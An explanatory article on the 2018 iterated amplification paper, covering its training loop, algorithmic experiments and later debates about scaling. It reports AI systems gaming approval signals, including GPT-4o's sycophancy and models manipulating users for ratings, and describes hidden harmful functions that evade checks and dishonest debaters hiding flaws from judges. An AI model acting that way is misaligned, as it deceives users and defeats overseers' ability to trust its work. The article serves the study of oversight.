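# Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's 2018 paper on iterated amplification

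## The problem the paper addressed and the training method it proposed

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning model on tasks that are too hard for any person to perform or judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, in one step. As the model improves, the person can repeat the cycle with harder pieces. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out the method and tested it on five small algorithmic problems. The work came out of OpenAI. Christiano and Amodei also presented the method in an OpenAI blog post, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (22 October 2018), as a preliminary idea that might become "a scalable approach to AI safety", meaning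 one that keeps working as models grow more capable.

Many later writers call the scheme iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Paul Christiano, the first author, later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to align AI with human interests. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

### Where a training signal comes from

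Training a model requires some measure of how well it is doing, which Christiano and colleagues call a "training signal". In supervised learning this is a label, the right answer attached to each example, and in reinforcement learning it is a reward, a score for what the model did. Machine-learning theory mostly takes the signal for granted and studies how to learn from it, as OpenAI pointed out, but in practice a model cannot learn a task if nobody can supply a signal for it.

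An algorithmic signal comes from a program: a few lines of code can count the score in a game of Go or check that a list is in order. A human signal comes from people, who either demonstrate the task, as when they label images, or judge the model's attempts at it. Other tasks are, in the authors' phrase, "beyond human scale". No single person can do them, and no single person can take in enough of the situation to tell whether a model has done them well. In 2018 the authors knew of no general way to produce a signal for such tasks. Christiano and colleagues give an example of each combination:

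| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Suppose a city wants a model to compare two designs for its transit system. Engineers could train the model to imitate human judgments, but those judgments may be far from the best possible. They could instead train it on the long-term results of real transit systems, but each new data point would take about ten years to collect.

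People in this position tend to pick a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure now and usually goes along with what they want. This causes problems when a model optimises the proxy hard. Christiano and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and give the example of user satisfaction. Users' ratings are easy to collect and are somewhat related to whether a product benefits people, but a model that maximises the ratings may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

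In 2025, OpenAI had a failure of the kind that the 2018 paper describes. On 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Trials with a small group of users had gone well, so user approval helped to hide the fault as well as to cause it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. It blamed several changes in combination, so the case does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

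### The overseer, the model and the team they form

The method trains a neural network, X, to answer questions with the help of an expert overseer, H, who is ideally a person. In ordinary training from human data, X would learn from what H can demonstrate or judge alone. In iterated amplification, H can call on several copies of the current X for help with a question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this combined system. X then learns from Amplify^H(X) in the way it would otherwise have learned from H.

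Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei chose to have H delegate to the copies of X, though other designs were possible. Given a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion that would help answer it, gets an answer from X, and then thinks of another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers Q. This splitting of questions is called decomposition. Christiano and his coauthors also chose to train X by supervised learning to predict the combined system's answers. For many important applications, they expected instead to learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximise it.

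In the transit comparison, H might ask one copy of X which design is more useful, another which costs more, and another what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split further. Usefulness depends on which routes and riders each design serves poorly, its capacity at bottlenecks, and how often it will be out of service. Cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and comparing it also requires deciding how to weigh spending now against spending later. The comparison involves value judgments as well as facts. For example, H at first decides how much money a shorter wait is worth while combining the answers.

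Many questions also come with a large body of material, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the context. Their example is a hundred-page design document and a question about the largest risks in carrying it out. X takes in the whole context, while H looks up small parts of it when needed. They hope that H can split each question into subquestions that depend on less of the document, down to questions about single facts. A person could then supervise work on material too long for them to read.

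Training takes far more examples than a person could work through, so the method also trains another network, H′, to imitate the overseer, H. H′ learns to predict which subquestions H would ask and what final answer H would give after seeing the subanswers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expected H′ to need much less data than a model that learns the whole task from an expert, because H′ learns only to break questions down and combine the subanswers, while X answers the subquestions.

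### The training loop

Four processes run at the same time:

1. The system draws a question Q, and Amplify^H(X) answers it. H asks Q1 and X answers A1, and so on through k subquestions, until H gives the final answer A. The system stores the transcript (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A).
2. H′ trains on these transcripts, learning to predict each of H's subquestions and H's final answer.
3. The system draws many more questions, and Amplify^H′(X), the same arrangement with H′ in H's seat, answers them. From each run the system keeps only the question and the final answer, the pair (Q, A).
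4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning. It learns to produce A directly from Q.

The processes have to run at the same time because each depends on the progress of the others. H′ must predict how H will react to X's answers, and those answers change as X learns, so H has to keep supplying new transcripts. X learns to answer the questions it is trained on, so the pool of questions has to include the subquestions H is likely to ask as well as the questions people care about for their own sake.

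At first X answers at random, so H's subquestions get nonsense answers and the combined system, Amplify^H(X), does no better than H alone. But H can answer some simple questions without help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones, get usable answers from X, and use them to answer the harder questions correctly. X then learns these answers too. At each point Amplify^H(X) is modestly better than X on its own, and, as Christiano and colleagues put it, X "chases this moving target". X has to learn easier questions first, because a hard question has no reliable training answer until X can answer its pieces.

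Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compare the loop with a recursive algorithm, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it. The simple answers are the base case, and splitting questions and combining their answers is the recursive step. They call solving a question through its pieces the amplification step. Training X on the results is the distillation step, because it replaces a slow process of many calls to X with a single call.

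After training, X answers users' questions directly, without H, H′ or subquestions. The question-answer pairs in process 4 don't show how H broke the question up, so X isn't trained to follow H's reasoning and may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei consider this a strength, because people can often divide an interesting problem into parts, but solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than considering them together. If all goes well, X approximates the behaviour of an "exponentially large team of copies of H", since each question splits into several, which split again, and the number of imagined helpers multiplies with every layer.

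### A worked example: the thirteenth power of a permutation

One of the paper's test problems gives a numerical example of the saving. A permutation σ of 64 items is a fixed shuffle that moves the item at position x to position σ(x), and σ^n(x) is that item's position after n shuffles. The context lists all 64 values of σ, and H may look up any one of them. The authors call "What is σ(x)?" a primitive question because H gets the correct answer by lookup, without X.

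H works by halving the exponent (in the experiments a hand-written program played the part of H). For an even exponent, H asks for half the shuffles, then for the same number again starting from the result. For an odd exponent, H does the same and adds one shuffle at the end. To find σ^13(x), then, H

- asks X for y = σ^6(x),
- asks X for z = σ^6(y),
- looks up σ(z), which is the answer.

H gets the result of 13 shuffles by calling X twice, for six shuffles each time, and using one lookup for the last shuffle. Without X, H would have to break each sixth power into two third powers and each third power into three lookups. The four third powers would take 12 lookups, and the last shuffle would bring the total to 13.

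Thirteen lookups are manageable, but fully expanding σ^n(x) always takes n lookups, so each extra binary digit in n roughly doubles the work. When H can call a trained X, H needs only two calls and at most one lookup for any exponent of 4 or more. For σ^63(x), the highest power in the experiments, H needs three operations instead of 63 lookups.

The same rule determines the order in which X can learn the powers of σ. H can square and cube σ by lookup alone, so the training answers for those powers are right from the start and X learns them first. X can next learn σ^4 to σ^7, which are built from squares and cubes. H needs one of these, σ^6, to compute σ^13. While X is still guessing at σ^6, most of the training answers for σ^13 are wrong. Once X gets σ^6 right, those answers are right too, and X can learn to go from x to σ^13(x) without stating y or z. Two further rounds of doubling take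 X up to σ^63. Each round expands only one layer and relies on X for everything beneath it, so no one ever carries out the full expansion.

### What the method assumes about people and tasks

A rule for halving an exponent is easy to write down. For tasks without such a rule, the method relies on a person who cannot perform or judge the whole task. OpenAI assumed that this person can identify clear smaller components of a given piece of the task and can do very small instances of it. The blog post's example is the security of a computer network. A person could split the problem of defending a collection of servers and routers into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. At the smallest scale, the person could tell whether a specific line in a log file is suspicious.

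Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei state the decomposition requirement in a weaker form. H only has to coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy alone, even if the improvement is small. If ten copies do 10% better than one, X can still learn from their combined answers. The subquestions about the transit system need not divide the problem efficiently, as long as the answers help "at all".

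Christiano and colleagues cite human organisations, which often far outperform individuals, as evidence that people can meet this condition. They argue that copies of X should in several respects be easier to coordinate than staff. Collaboration among the copies can be wasteful and still be useful for training, whereas an organisation has to justify its overheads. The copies can also work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel, a common obstacle for human teams, are not a problem. And because every copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given, H does not have to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. This last point assumes that training has produced the X its designers intended.

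This is an argument from analogy, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei left a convincing demonstration to future work. The weak condition also has to hold repeatedly. A 10% gain over the current X yields a better X, but H must then find a way to organise copies of the better X so that together they outperform a single copy. Evans and colleagues describe a version in which people break tasks at each level of difficulty into tasks at the level just below. They call it a "strong assumption" that people can do this for every task, and researchers have disputed it since.

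### Debate and expert iteration

A few months before the amplification paper, Christiano and Amodei had helped to propose another way of supervising models on questions that people cannot judge directly. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents argue for their answers, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Debate and amplification both use AI to help a person through the subquestions that matter. In amplification an independent copy of X, the model being trained, answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answer comes from a debater defending a position on the main question. A debate judge gives one verdict on the whole exchange, while amplification provides feedback at every step.

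The two methods also require slightly different things of people. Debate works if lying is harder than refuting a lie, while amplification in its basic form works if lying is harder than asking the questions that would expose the lie, which a person has to think of. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday destination. If the judge can compare any two places, a debate needs only two moves, because one agent names a place and the other wins by naming a better one. Amplification has to narrow the list in stages, so comparing 64 places in pairs takes six layers of questions. The difference disappears if a second model, trained to find inconsistencies in the first model's answers, takes over the questioning. Irving and colleagues expected the two methods to have similar capabilities in theory.

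The training loop most closely resembles those used in programs that play board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and used it to train a neural network to play Hex. The expert was a slow tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. The apprentice was a fast network that learned to imitate the search, and the improved network then guided the next search, making it stronger. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a similar loop for Go. It started from random play, and after three days of games against itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). In iterated amplification, X takes the place of the apprentice and Amplify^H(X) takes the place of the search.

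The rules of Hex and Go settle who has won, and the search looks for moves that lead to a win. Iterated amplification has no such external objective. Whether one answer about a transit system is better than another depends only on how H splits the question and combines the answers, including which considerations H asks about and how much weight H gives to cost against convenience. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei want X to learn this objective while it learns to pursue it. The usual approach is to specify a reward function first and then train a capable agent to maximise it. The drawback of their method is that there is no final score to correct mistakes against. If X gives a wrong subanswer and the error survives when H combines the answers, the next version of X trains on it. A commenter on one of Christiano's posts remarked that in Go somebody eventually wins, which keeps the program's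 predictions tied to reality. Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2019) in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and added that this had been part of the motivation for the experiments.

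## What the experiments on five algorithmic tasks showed

Even without human involvement, training could have been unstable or impractically slow, because X learns from targets that change as it improves and no outside score corrects its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues checked for this on five small tasks whose correct answers a program can compute. OpenAI said it started there because tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and working with real people would have added complications. So a hand-written program played the part of H, and the researchers pretended not to know the direct solutions.

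### The five tasks

In every task X receives a context, which is a set of randomly generated facts, and answers questions about it. At full size the tasks are:

- In permutation powering, the task behind the σ^13 example, X finds σ^n(x) for exponents from 2 to 63.
- In sequential assignments, X finds the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions, each of which is either a number from 1 to 8 or a given function f of two earlier variables.
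- In wildcard search, X adds up a function's values, each of them −1, 0 or 1, over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`.
- In shortest path, X finds the distance between two points in a directed graph, a network of 64 points (vertices) with 128 one-way links (edges).
- In union find, X names the label of the tree containing a given vertex, where 64 vertices form eight separate trees with one labelled vertex in each.

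H has a short rule for splitting each kind of question. In sequential assignments, it looks up the definition of a variable, asks X for the values of the two variables in that definition, and looks up f of the results. In wildcard search, it replaces the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, asks X for the two sums, and adds them. In union find, it asks X for a vertex on the way from the given vertex to the labelled one, then asks for the label of that vertex's tree. None of these rules is efficient if H applies it recursively without X. For example, a pattern with six wildcards takes 64 lookups.

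### How H finds a shortest path

The shortest-path rule is more elaborate. H can look up whether an edge runs from one vertex to another, and it can look up a random neighbour of x, meaning a vertex that x has an edge to. To find the distance from x to y, H

1. looks up whether an edge runs from x to y, and if so answers 1;
2. otherwise asks X for the first vertex on the path from x to y, and calls the reply z;
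3. looks up whether an edge runs from x to z, and if not answers "?";
4. asks X for the distance from z to y, and answers with that number plus 1.

Step 2 relies on X to name the first vertex on a path, so X has to learn to answer that question too. To produce training answers for it, H

1. asks X for the first vertex on the path from x to y, and calls the reply z;
2. picks a rival, w, by tossing a coin between asking X the same question again and looking up a random neighbour of x;
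3. looks up whether x has an edge to z and whether it has one to w;
4. answers with a random neighbour of x if neither is a neighbour, or with the one that is if only one is;
5. if both are neighbours, asks X how far each of them is from y, and answers with the closer one.

(In the last step the paper has H measure the distances from z, which must be a slip for y.)

In the second procedure, H asks X the same question it is trying to answer, rather than smaller ones, and then looks for a better answer. A vertex in these graphs has two outgoing edges on average, so a random neighbour is a plausible alternative to X's answer. Whenever that neighbour is closer to y, X trains on a better answer than the one it gave. H compares only two candidates and relies on many repetitions to find the closest neighbour, whereas the textbook recursion, which Evans and colleagues present alongside this procedure,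 compares all the neighbours and takes the minimum. This is the clearest example in the experiments of the weak condition described earlier, that the team only has to do a little better than one copy of X.

The lookups also catch some of X's mistakes. If X returns a vertex that x has no edge to, H discards it or answers "?", which H uses in all five tasks when the replies are inconsistent or inconclusive. The lookups don't catch a distance that is wrong but plausible.

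### The training runs and the comparison model

X is a small Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies large language models. Six layers process the context as an unordered set of facts, and three more answer questions about it. Christiano and colleagues made training about ten times faster by having X process each context once and then answer as many questions as there were facts, 64 or 128 by the end of training. Each run took 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts. To keep the targets steady, the researchers answered the subquestions with an average of X over roughly the last 1,000 batches rather than its latest version.

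Like H, H′ never saw the whole context and learned facts about it only by asking primitive questions.

Training began with problems of size 8, such as a shuffle of eight items. Whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data, the problem size went up a step, to a maximum of 64. Answers of "?" were excluded from the 85% because they are easy to predict. Supervised learning also needed this gradual schedule to learn the tasks in a reasonable time, so the schedule did not give amplification an advantage. For the amplified model, the 85% measured agreement with the combined system's answers, which could be wrong.

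The comparison model learned each task by supervised learning from the correct answers, which the amplified model never saw. Christiano and colleagues tracked both models' accuracy on new problems, a third of size 8, a third of size 64 and the rest in between.

### Nearly as fast as learning from the right answers

The amplified model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as the comparison model. Christiano and colleagues report "at worst a modest slowdown", measured in training steps. They present accuracy as learning curves and give no table of final scores.

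They counted a near-tie as success because the comparison model was trained on correct answers, which the method's intended users would lack. Nobody has millions of correct answers to questions about transit systems, for example. Where such answers exist, training on them directly is the obvious choice, and amplification could hardly be expected to beat it. The comparison model therefore shows roughly how well this network can learn the task under ideal conditions, and the gap between the two curves shows how much performance is lost without the answers. OpenAI described the aim as matching supervised learning "with less information", and the small gap means that the experiments met it.

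Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce its own training answers. One run of Amplify^H′(X) calls X and H′ between 3 and 10 times each. X then trains on the question-answer pair about 10 times before the system discards it. Producing a pair therefore takes about as much computation as training on it. The researchers produced the pairs on a second machine working in parallel, so the runs took no more time.

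The expert's workload fell sharply. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, which would be far too many to buy from an expert. The amplified model called on H this often over a whole training run:

| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |

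X still trained on a huge number of examples, but H′ and X generated them. H′ needed so few examples from H because the splitting rules in these tasks are only a few lines long. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need many more for realistic tasks, where imitating H might require a high-quality language model. They still expected iterated amplification to reduce the number of examples needed from H, since splitting a task with X's help is easier than solving it without X.

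### How errors grow with depth

For permutation powering, the paper also plots the accuracy of X and of Amplify^H′(X) at each recursion depth. If a lookup counts as depth zero, squares and cubes of σ are at depth one, fourth to seventh powers at depth two, and 32nd to 63rd powers at depth five.

At depth one, where lookups are enough, the combined system's accuracy quickly approached 100%. X's accuracy was slightly lower because it was learning to imitate the system's answers. At depth two, the combined system did slightly worse than X had at depth one, because it needed two correct answers from X to get one right, and X did a little worse than the combined system. This pattern continued through depth five, with some accuracy lost at each depth when the system combined subanswers and more lost when X imitated the result.

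An invented example shows how such losses could compound. Suppose that imitation adds 0.1% of error at every depth, and that an answer is right only if both of its subanswers are right. If e_d is X's error rate at depth d, then roughly

e_d = 2e_(d−1) + 0.1%, with e_0 = 0,

which gives

e_d = (2^d − 1) × 0.1%.

X then gets 0.1% of squares and cubes wrong, 0.3% of answers at depth two, and 3.1% at depth five. That might be tolerable, but the error rate roughly doubles with each further layer. The formula only works while errors are rare, so it doesn't apply at depth ten. An answer there depends on 1,023 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of error. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%, so X would be wrong about 64% of the time.

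This arithmetic assumes that X copies every wrong answer in its training data. Richard Möhn, whose project Christiano funded, tested that assumption on a small scale by adapting the paper's code to inject errors into the overseer's work and training a tiny model on easy versions of permutation powering. X became more reliable than the overseer it was learning from. This was a single result from quick runs, and Möhn reported that mistakes had made some of the other results useless. Möhn had planned to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, but left alignment research in 2020.

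### Random errors and systematic errors

X can do better than its teacher when the teacher's errors have no pattern. Suppose H′ gives a random wrong answer to one question in a hundred. The other 99 answers fit one rule, so a network that learns the rule will also get the hundredth question right.

A consistent error, however, could go unnoticed. If a bug made H skip the last lookup whenever the exponent was odd, H would compute σ^3 as σ^2, and σ^7, which it builds from two cubes, as σ^4. The error would carry over to larger exponents until X learned to round every exponent down to a power of two, answering σ^63 with σ^32. X would agree perfectly with its training data and pass the 85% test at every size. Only a comparison with the ground truth would reveal the error, and there is no ground truth on the tasks the method is meant for.

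Later experiments on self-training support this, though most of them involve no overseer. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had small Transformers label slightly harder problems, train on those labels, and repeat the process with harder problems still. When the researchers planted errors in the labels for an addition task, the models tolerated them up to a threshold, beyond which performance collapsed. Errors that resembled the models' own mistakes, such as dropped digits or digits off by one, did more harm than random numbers. The models also memorised many of their past mistakes, yet could still learn the general rule and treat the bad examples as exceptions. In a multiplication task, keeping only the labels on which at least four of five separately trained models agreed raised the accuracy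 of one set of labels from 31% to 93.3%. Such voting removes errors that differ between models, but it would not fix the skipped lookup, because every model would make the same mistake.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) state the principle exactly for a simpler class of models, linear learners that minimise squared error. In the basic case, such a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The theorem does not cover X, which is not a linear learner, but a Transformer can represent errors like "skip the last step when the exponent is odd".

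The closest recent counterpart to the 2018 experiments showed both kinds of error. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), Shin, Chen and colleagues trained small Transformers on answers that a fixed rule assembled from the models' own answers to easier problems. In one task, the model had to find a route through a grid of connected rooms. Training started with one room and added another in each of twelve rounds. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. If single-room errors had only compounded, the better model would have averaged about 96%, so most of its loss must have come from elsewhere, probably from learning to give long routes in one step.

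For addition, Shin and colleagues used a flawed rule that splits long numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks, and writes the results side by side. It fails whenever a digit has to carry from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, it gives 33105 instead of 3405. Models trained on these answers improved at first and then got worse. When the researchers removed the examples with such carries, improvement resumed, and the models even solved sums that needed them. But the researchers could remove those examples only because they knew where the rule failed, which a person splitting up an unfamiliar problem may not know.

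### What the design leaves out

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge how much they simplified. They used a program in place of H, so the experiments don't test whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn the messier ways in which people would do it. The tasks involve no ordinary language. Each fact is a string of two to eight symbols, usually from a vocabulary of a few dozen at most. The researchers also did not try the reward-based version of the method.

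All five tasks have known algorithms, which made comparison with ground truth possible but also made the tasks favourable, because the comparison model had shown that a Transformer could learn each of them in a single step. Evans and colleagues point out that not every task can be learned this way. A small network may be unable to multiply large numbers in one step even when it trains on correct answers, and no model can always compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one step. The experiments therefore tested whether X can learn a learnable task without labels, but not how often hard tasks are learnable in a single step.

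The researchers also chose the mix of training questions so that every subquestion H might ask would come up reasonably often. In permutation powering, they gave each of the five depths an equal share of the questions. If they had picked exponents evenly from 2 to 63, only 2 in 62 questions would have been about squares and cubes, on which all the others depend. On a real task, the designer would have to find a suitable mix without a list of the subquestions. Shin and colleagues found a related gap in the training data of models that learned to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string by taking the longer of the runs in its two halves. No training answer contained a run longer than those in the halves, so accuracy fell almost to zero when a run crossed the midpoint and was three symbols longer than either. Overall accuracy stayed high because such strings were rare.

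Evans and colleagues note that the experiments used a new model for each task. Each task's problems broke down into smaller ones of much the same kind. None of the five tasks required the breadth needed to compare two transit designs, where a single X would have to give useful answers about construction costs, passenger numbers and the value of a shorter wait.

Few people have independently checked the results. Christiano and Shlegeris released their code but warned that it might not run and was not meant for reproducing the paper. William Saunders and Möhn later got it working. Möhn reports that a tiny model needs about 4,000 training steps to come close to 100% accuracy on permutation powering, so the loop also works when other people run it, at least on a small version of one task.

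## Arguments about whether the method can scale to hard real tasks

The paper's experiments used tasks that a short program could split up and a small network could learn. Researchers were already arguing about how the method would perform on harder tasks before the paper appeared. In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, wrote a long critique of the scheme as Christiano had explained it in blog posts and conversation. Christiano answered it point by point, and much of the later argument is about the same issues.

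### Whether people can split up hard thinking

Yudkowsky doubted that many short stretches of thinking could add up to a deep insight. In the version of the method he had heard, each simulated person works for at most a day, because training needs many examples of a person's work and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. He imagined clever agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by evening, and asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This technique trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the error, without computing the full table of them. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no everyday picture for the whole technique. He thought nobody would invent it without understanding calculus, which these agents have no time to learn.

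Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected that to be enough, because even people who each had little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. He wanted to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky by experiment, using simple tasks on which they would predict different results. Yudkowsky's example, inventing algorithms, was unsuitable because it was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

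John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people's experience of dividing work already provided evidence against the method scaling to hard tasks. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some work well. But iterated amplification has to divide a task into subproblems, and then divide every one of those in turn. If there is even one that people cannot split without missing a crucial consideration, the whole answer may be wrong. He had AI alignment in mind, and expected it to contain many such subproblems.

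A reader with experience of engineering design described how splitting up a task can go wrong. On his projects, the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes to use a different algorithm, which someone who saw only the laser would have missed. The best fix for a problem with a chip was sometimes to realise that users wanted something slightly different. Ten people could manage such a project because they explained things to one another until their knowledge overlapped. He thought 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

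Other readers agreed with Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei that copies of a model would be easier to coordinate than human staff. They added that every copy can use a good working procedure once someone has devised it, and that if each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of training approximate an organisation of 2^100 agents. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone who expects this trend to reverse at enormous sizes needs to give a reason.

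Wentworth's argument is strong against the claim that the method works for every task, but weaker against the claim that it is useful, because an indivisible subproblem does no harm if X can already solve it whole. The networks of 2018 started from random guesses, but a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, so it can solve some indivisible problems. H then has to take those answers on trust, because H can't build them from smaller pieces.

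If X cannot solve the subproblem either, training stalls. The small gain that Christiano and colleagues ask for must recur at every level of ability and survive distillation. Suppose a single number measures ability and a team scores 10% higher than one copy of X. The next X is better only if it loses less than about 9% of the team's score when it learns to imitate the team. Yudkowsky gave the example of a Go-playing network whose moves improve the longer it runs, up to a limit. Training a second network to reproduce the first one's state after 100 steps, then running it for 200 more, would not take it past that limit. No outside score would show that it had stopped improving. Argument alone cannot establish where the limit lies for people splitting up real tasks.

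### Whether well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole

Yudkowsky's other main objection applies even if the splitting works. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room, following written rules for handling Chinese symbols so that the room gives fluent replies. Searle concluded that following such rules is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky argued instead that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. He argued that, for the same reason, the person has no influence over what the room says, so if the room orders a meal, the order will not reflect the person's taste in food.

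Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each work for a day and pass questions along, none of them seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Even if these people are decent, their decency affects only what they understand. Someone asked only to add up the price of steel for a transit line cannot object to a plan to demolish a neighbourhood. Letting people depart from the rules whenever they see fit would not help much, because they would not know when to do so.

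He also pointed out how hard it is to verify that work does what its users asked and nothing else. Suppose an AI writes a program to solve a Rubik's cube. Anyone can run the program to see whether it solves the cube, but it is much harder to rule out that it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Training that rewards solved cubes will not penalise the hidden function.

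Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, since the imitation would have no aims that the person lacked. He found this the most interesting part of Christiano's approach. But exact imitation can be harder than outdoing the original. Copying a great Go player's style so well that a scholar could not tell the difference would take more skill than beating that player. If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise the same would probably be safe, but one that only looked right to human inspectors could differ from him in any way they were unable to detect.

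Christiano replied that he proposed to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. He was not relying on exact imitation, or on the principle that a system of benign parts must be benign. In his view, harmful aims come from particular optimisation pressures, such as training that rewards whatever wins approval. His proposal depends on solving two further problems. One is informed oversight, which requires the team supervising a model to understand enough of its reasoning to notice when an action has a bad purpose. The other is reliability, which requires finding the rare situations in which a model would behave badly, or showing that there are none. He called both problems hard, and said that proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

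Wentworth later suggested how harmful optimisation might arise without anyone intending it. In a very large tree of questions and answers, some helper far down will ignore the question and send up an urgent, persuasive message instead. If the person above finds it convincing, they pass it up another level. This selection repeats at every level, so the messages that reach the top may be the ones best at getting people to pass them on, whether or not they are true. Honest helpers do not prevent this, because the selection acts on the messages.

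Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that good parts are not enough, but disagreed about how hard it would be to meet the other conditions. Yudkowsky suspected that anyone who could meet them would already know how to align a powerful AI. Christiano answered that other approaches to alignment face the same difficulties. That is a reason to work on these difficulties, but it does not show that amplification overcomes them. Neither informed oversight nor reliability has a general solution.

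### Whether one model can absorb the team's work

Even if a team of copies gives good answers, X still has to learn to give them in one step. Evans and colleagues use multiplication as an example. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then keep splitting until only single-digit products and multiplication by ten remain. This always gives the right product but takes many steps, whereas distillation is supposed to produce a network that can compute something like 79,332 × 2,927 in a single call. Small, simple networks fail at this even when trained on correct answers, and amplification makes learning harder still.

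A bigger network might learn to multiply, but making networks bigger doesn't solve the problem in general. If every question splits in two, 40 layers of splitting produce 2^40, or about a trillion, small questions. A single call to a network does a fixed amount of computation, which is not enough if the answer depends on all the small questions and there is no pattern to exploit.

Evans and colleagues also describe a case where imperfect distillation was very useful. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, compresses an exponentially large tree of possible moves into one network. The network plays imperfectly but impressively by human standards, and it plays better with the help of search. A comparable result on transit planning would be valuable, but a bad shortcut in planning may go unnoticed, unlike one in chess, which loses games.

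Evans and colleagues suggest that where distillation fails, a system could keep the slower team for hard questions and use a single call for the rest. The number of calls would depend on how often the system uses the team and how many layers it expands. If it sent one question in ten to a team that called X and H′ ten times each, the maximum in the 2018 experiments, it would average 2.9 calls per question. If each of the team's ten calls to X became a 20-call run, the average would rise to about 22.

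Yudkowsky objected that one proposed safeguard would make the system a million times slower than its rivals. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable and added that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal, since developers could turn to something cheaper and less safe. By that standard, the system can occasionally fall back on one layer of the team, provided that X can recognise the questions it would get wrong, but it still needs distillation.

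### Flaws that nobody can locate

Christiano helped discover another obstacle while working on debate. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on trials in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number N, and argues that there is no factor below N and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which without information about the factors. The dishonest debater then keeps splitting each range in two. After 20 rounds there are about a million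 ranges, at most two of which contain a factor, so a judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

The same trick works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second counts as true in formal logic, because its condition is not met. The debater can split any claim that is challenged in the same way. After n rounds of splitting every claim, one of 2^n claims is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether statements like A are true.

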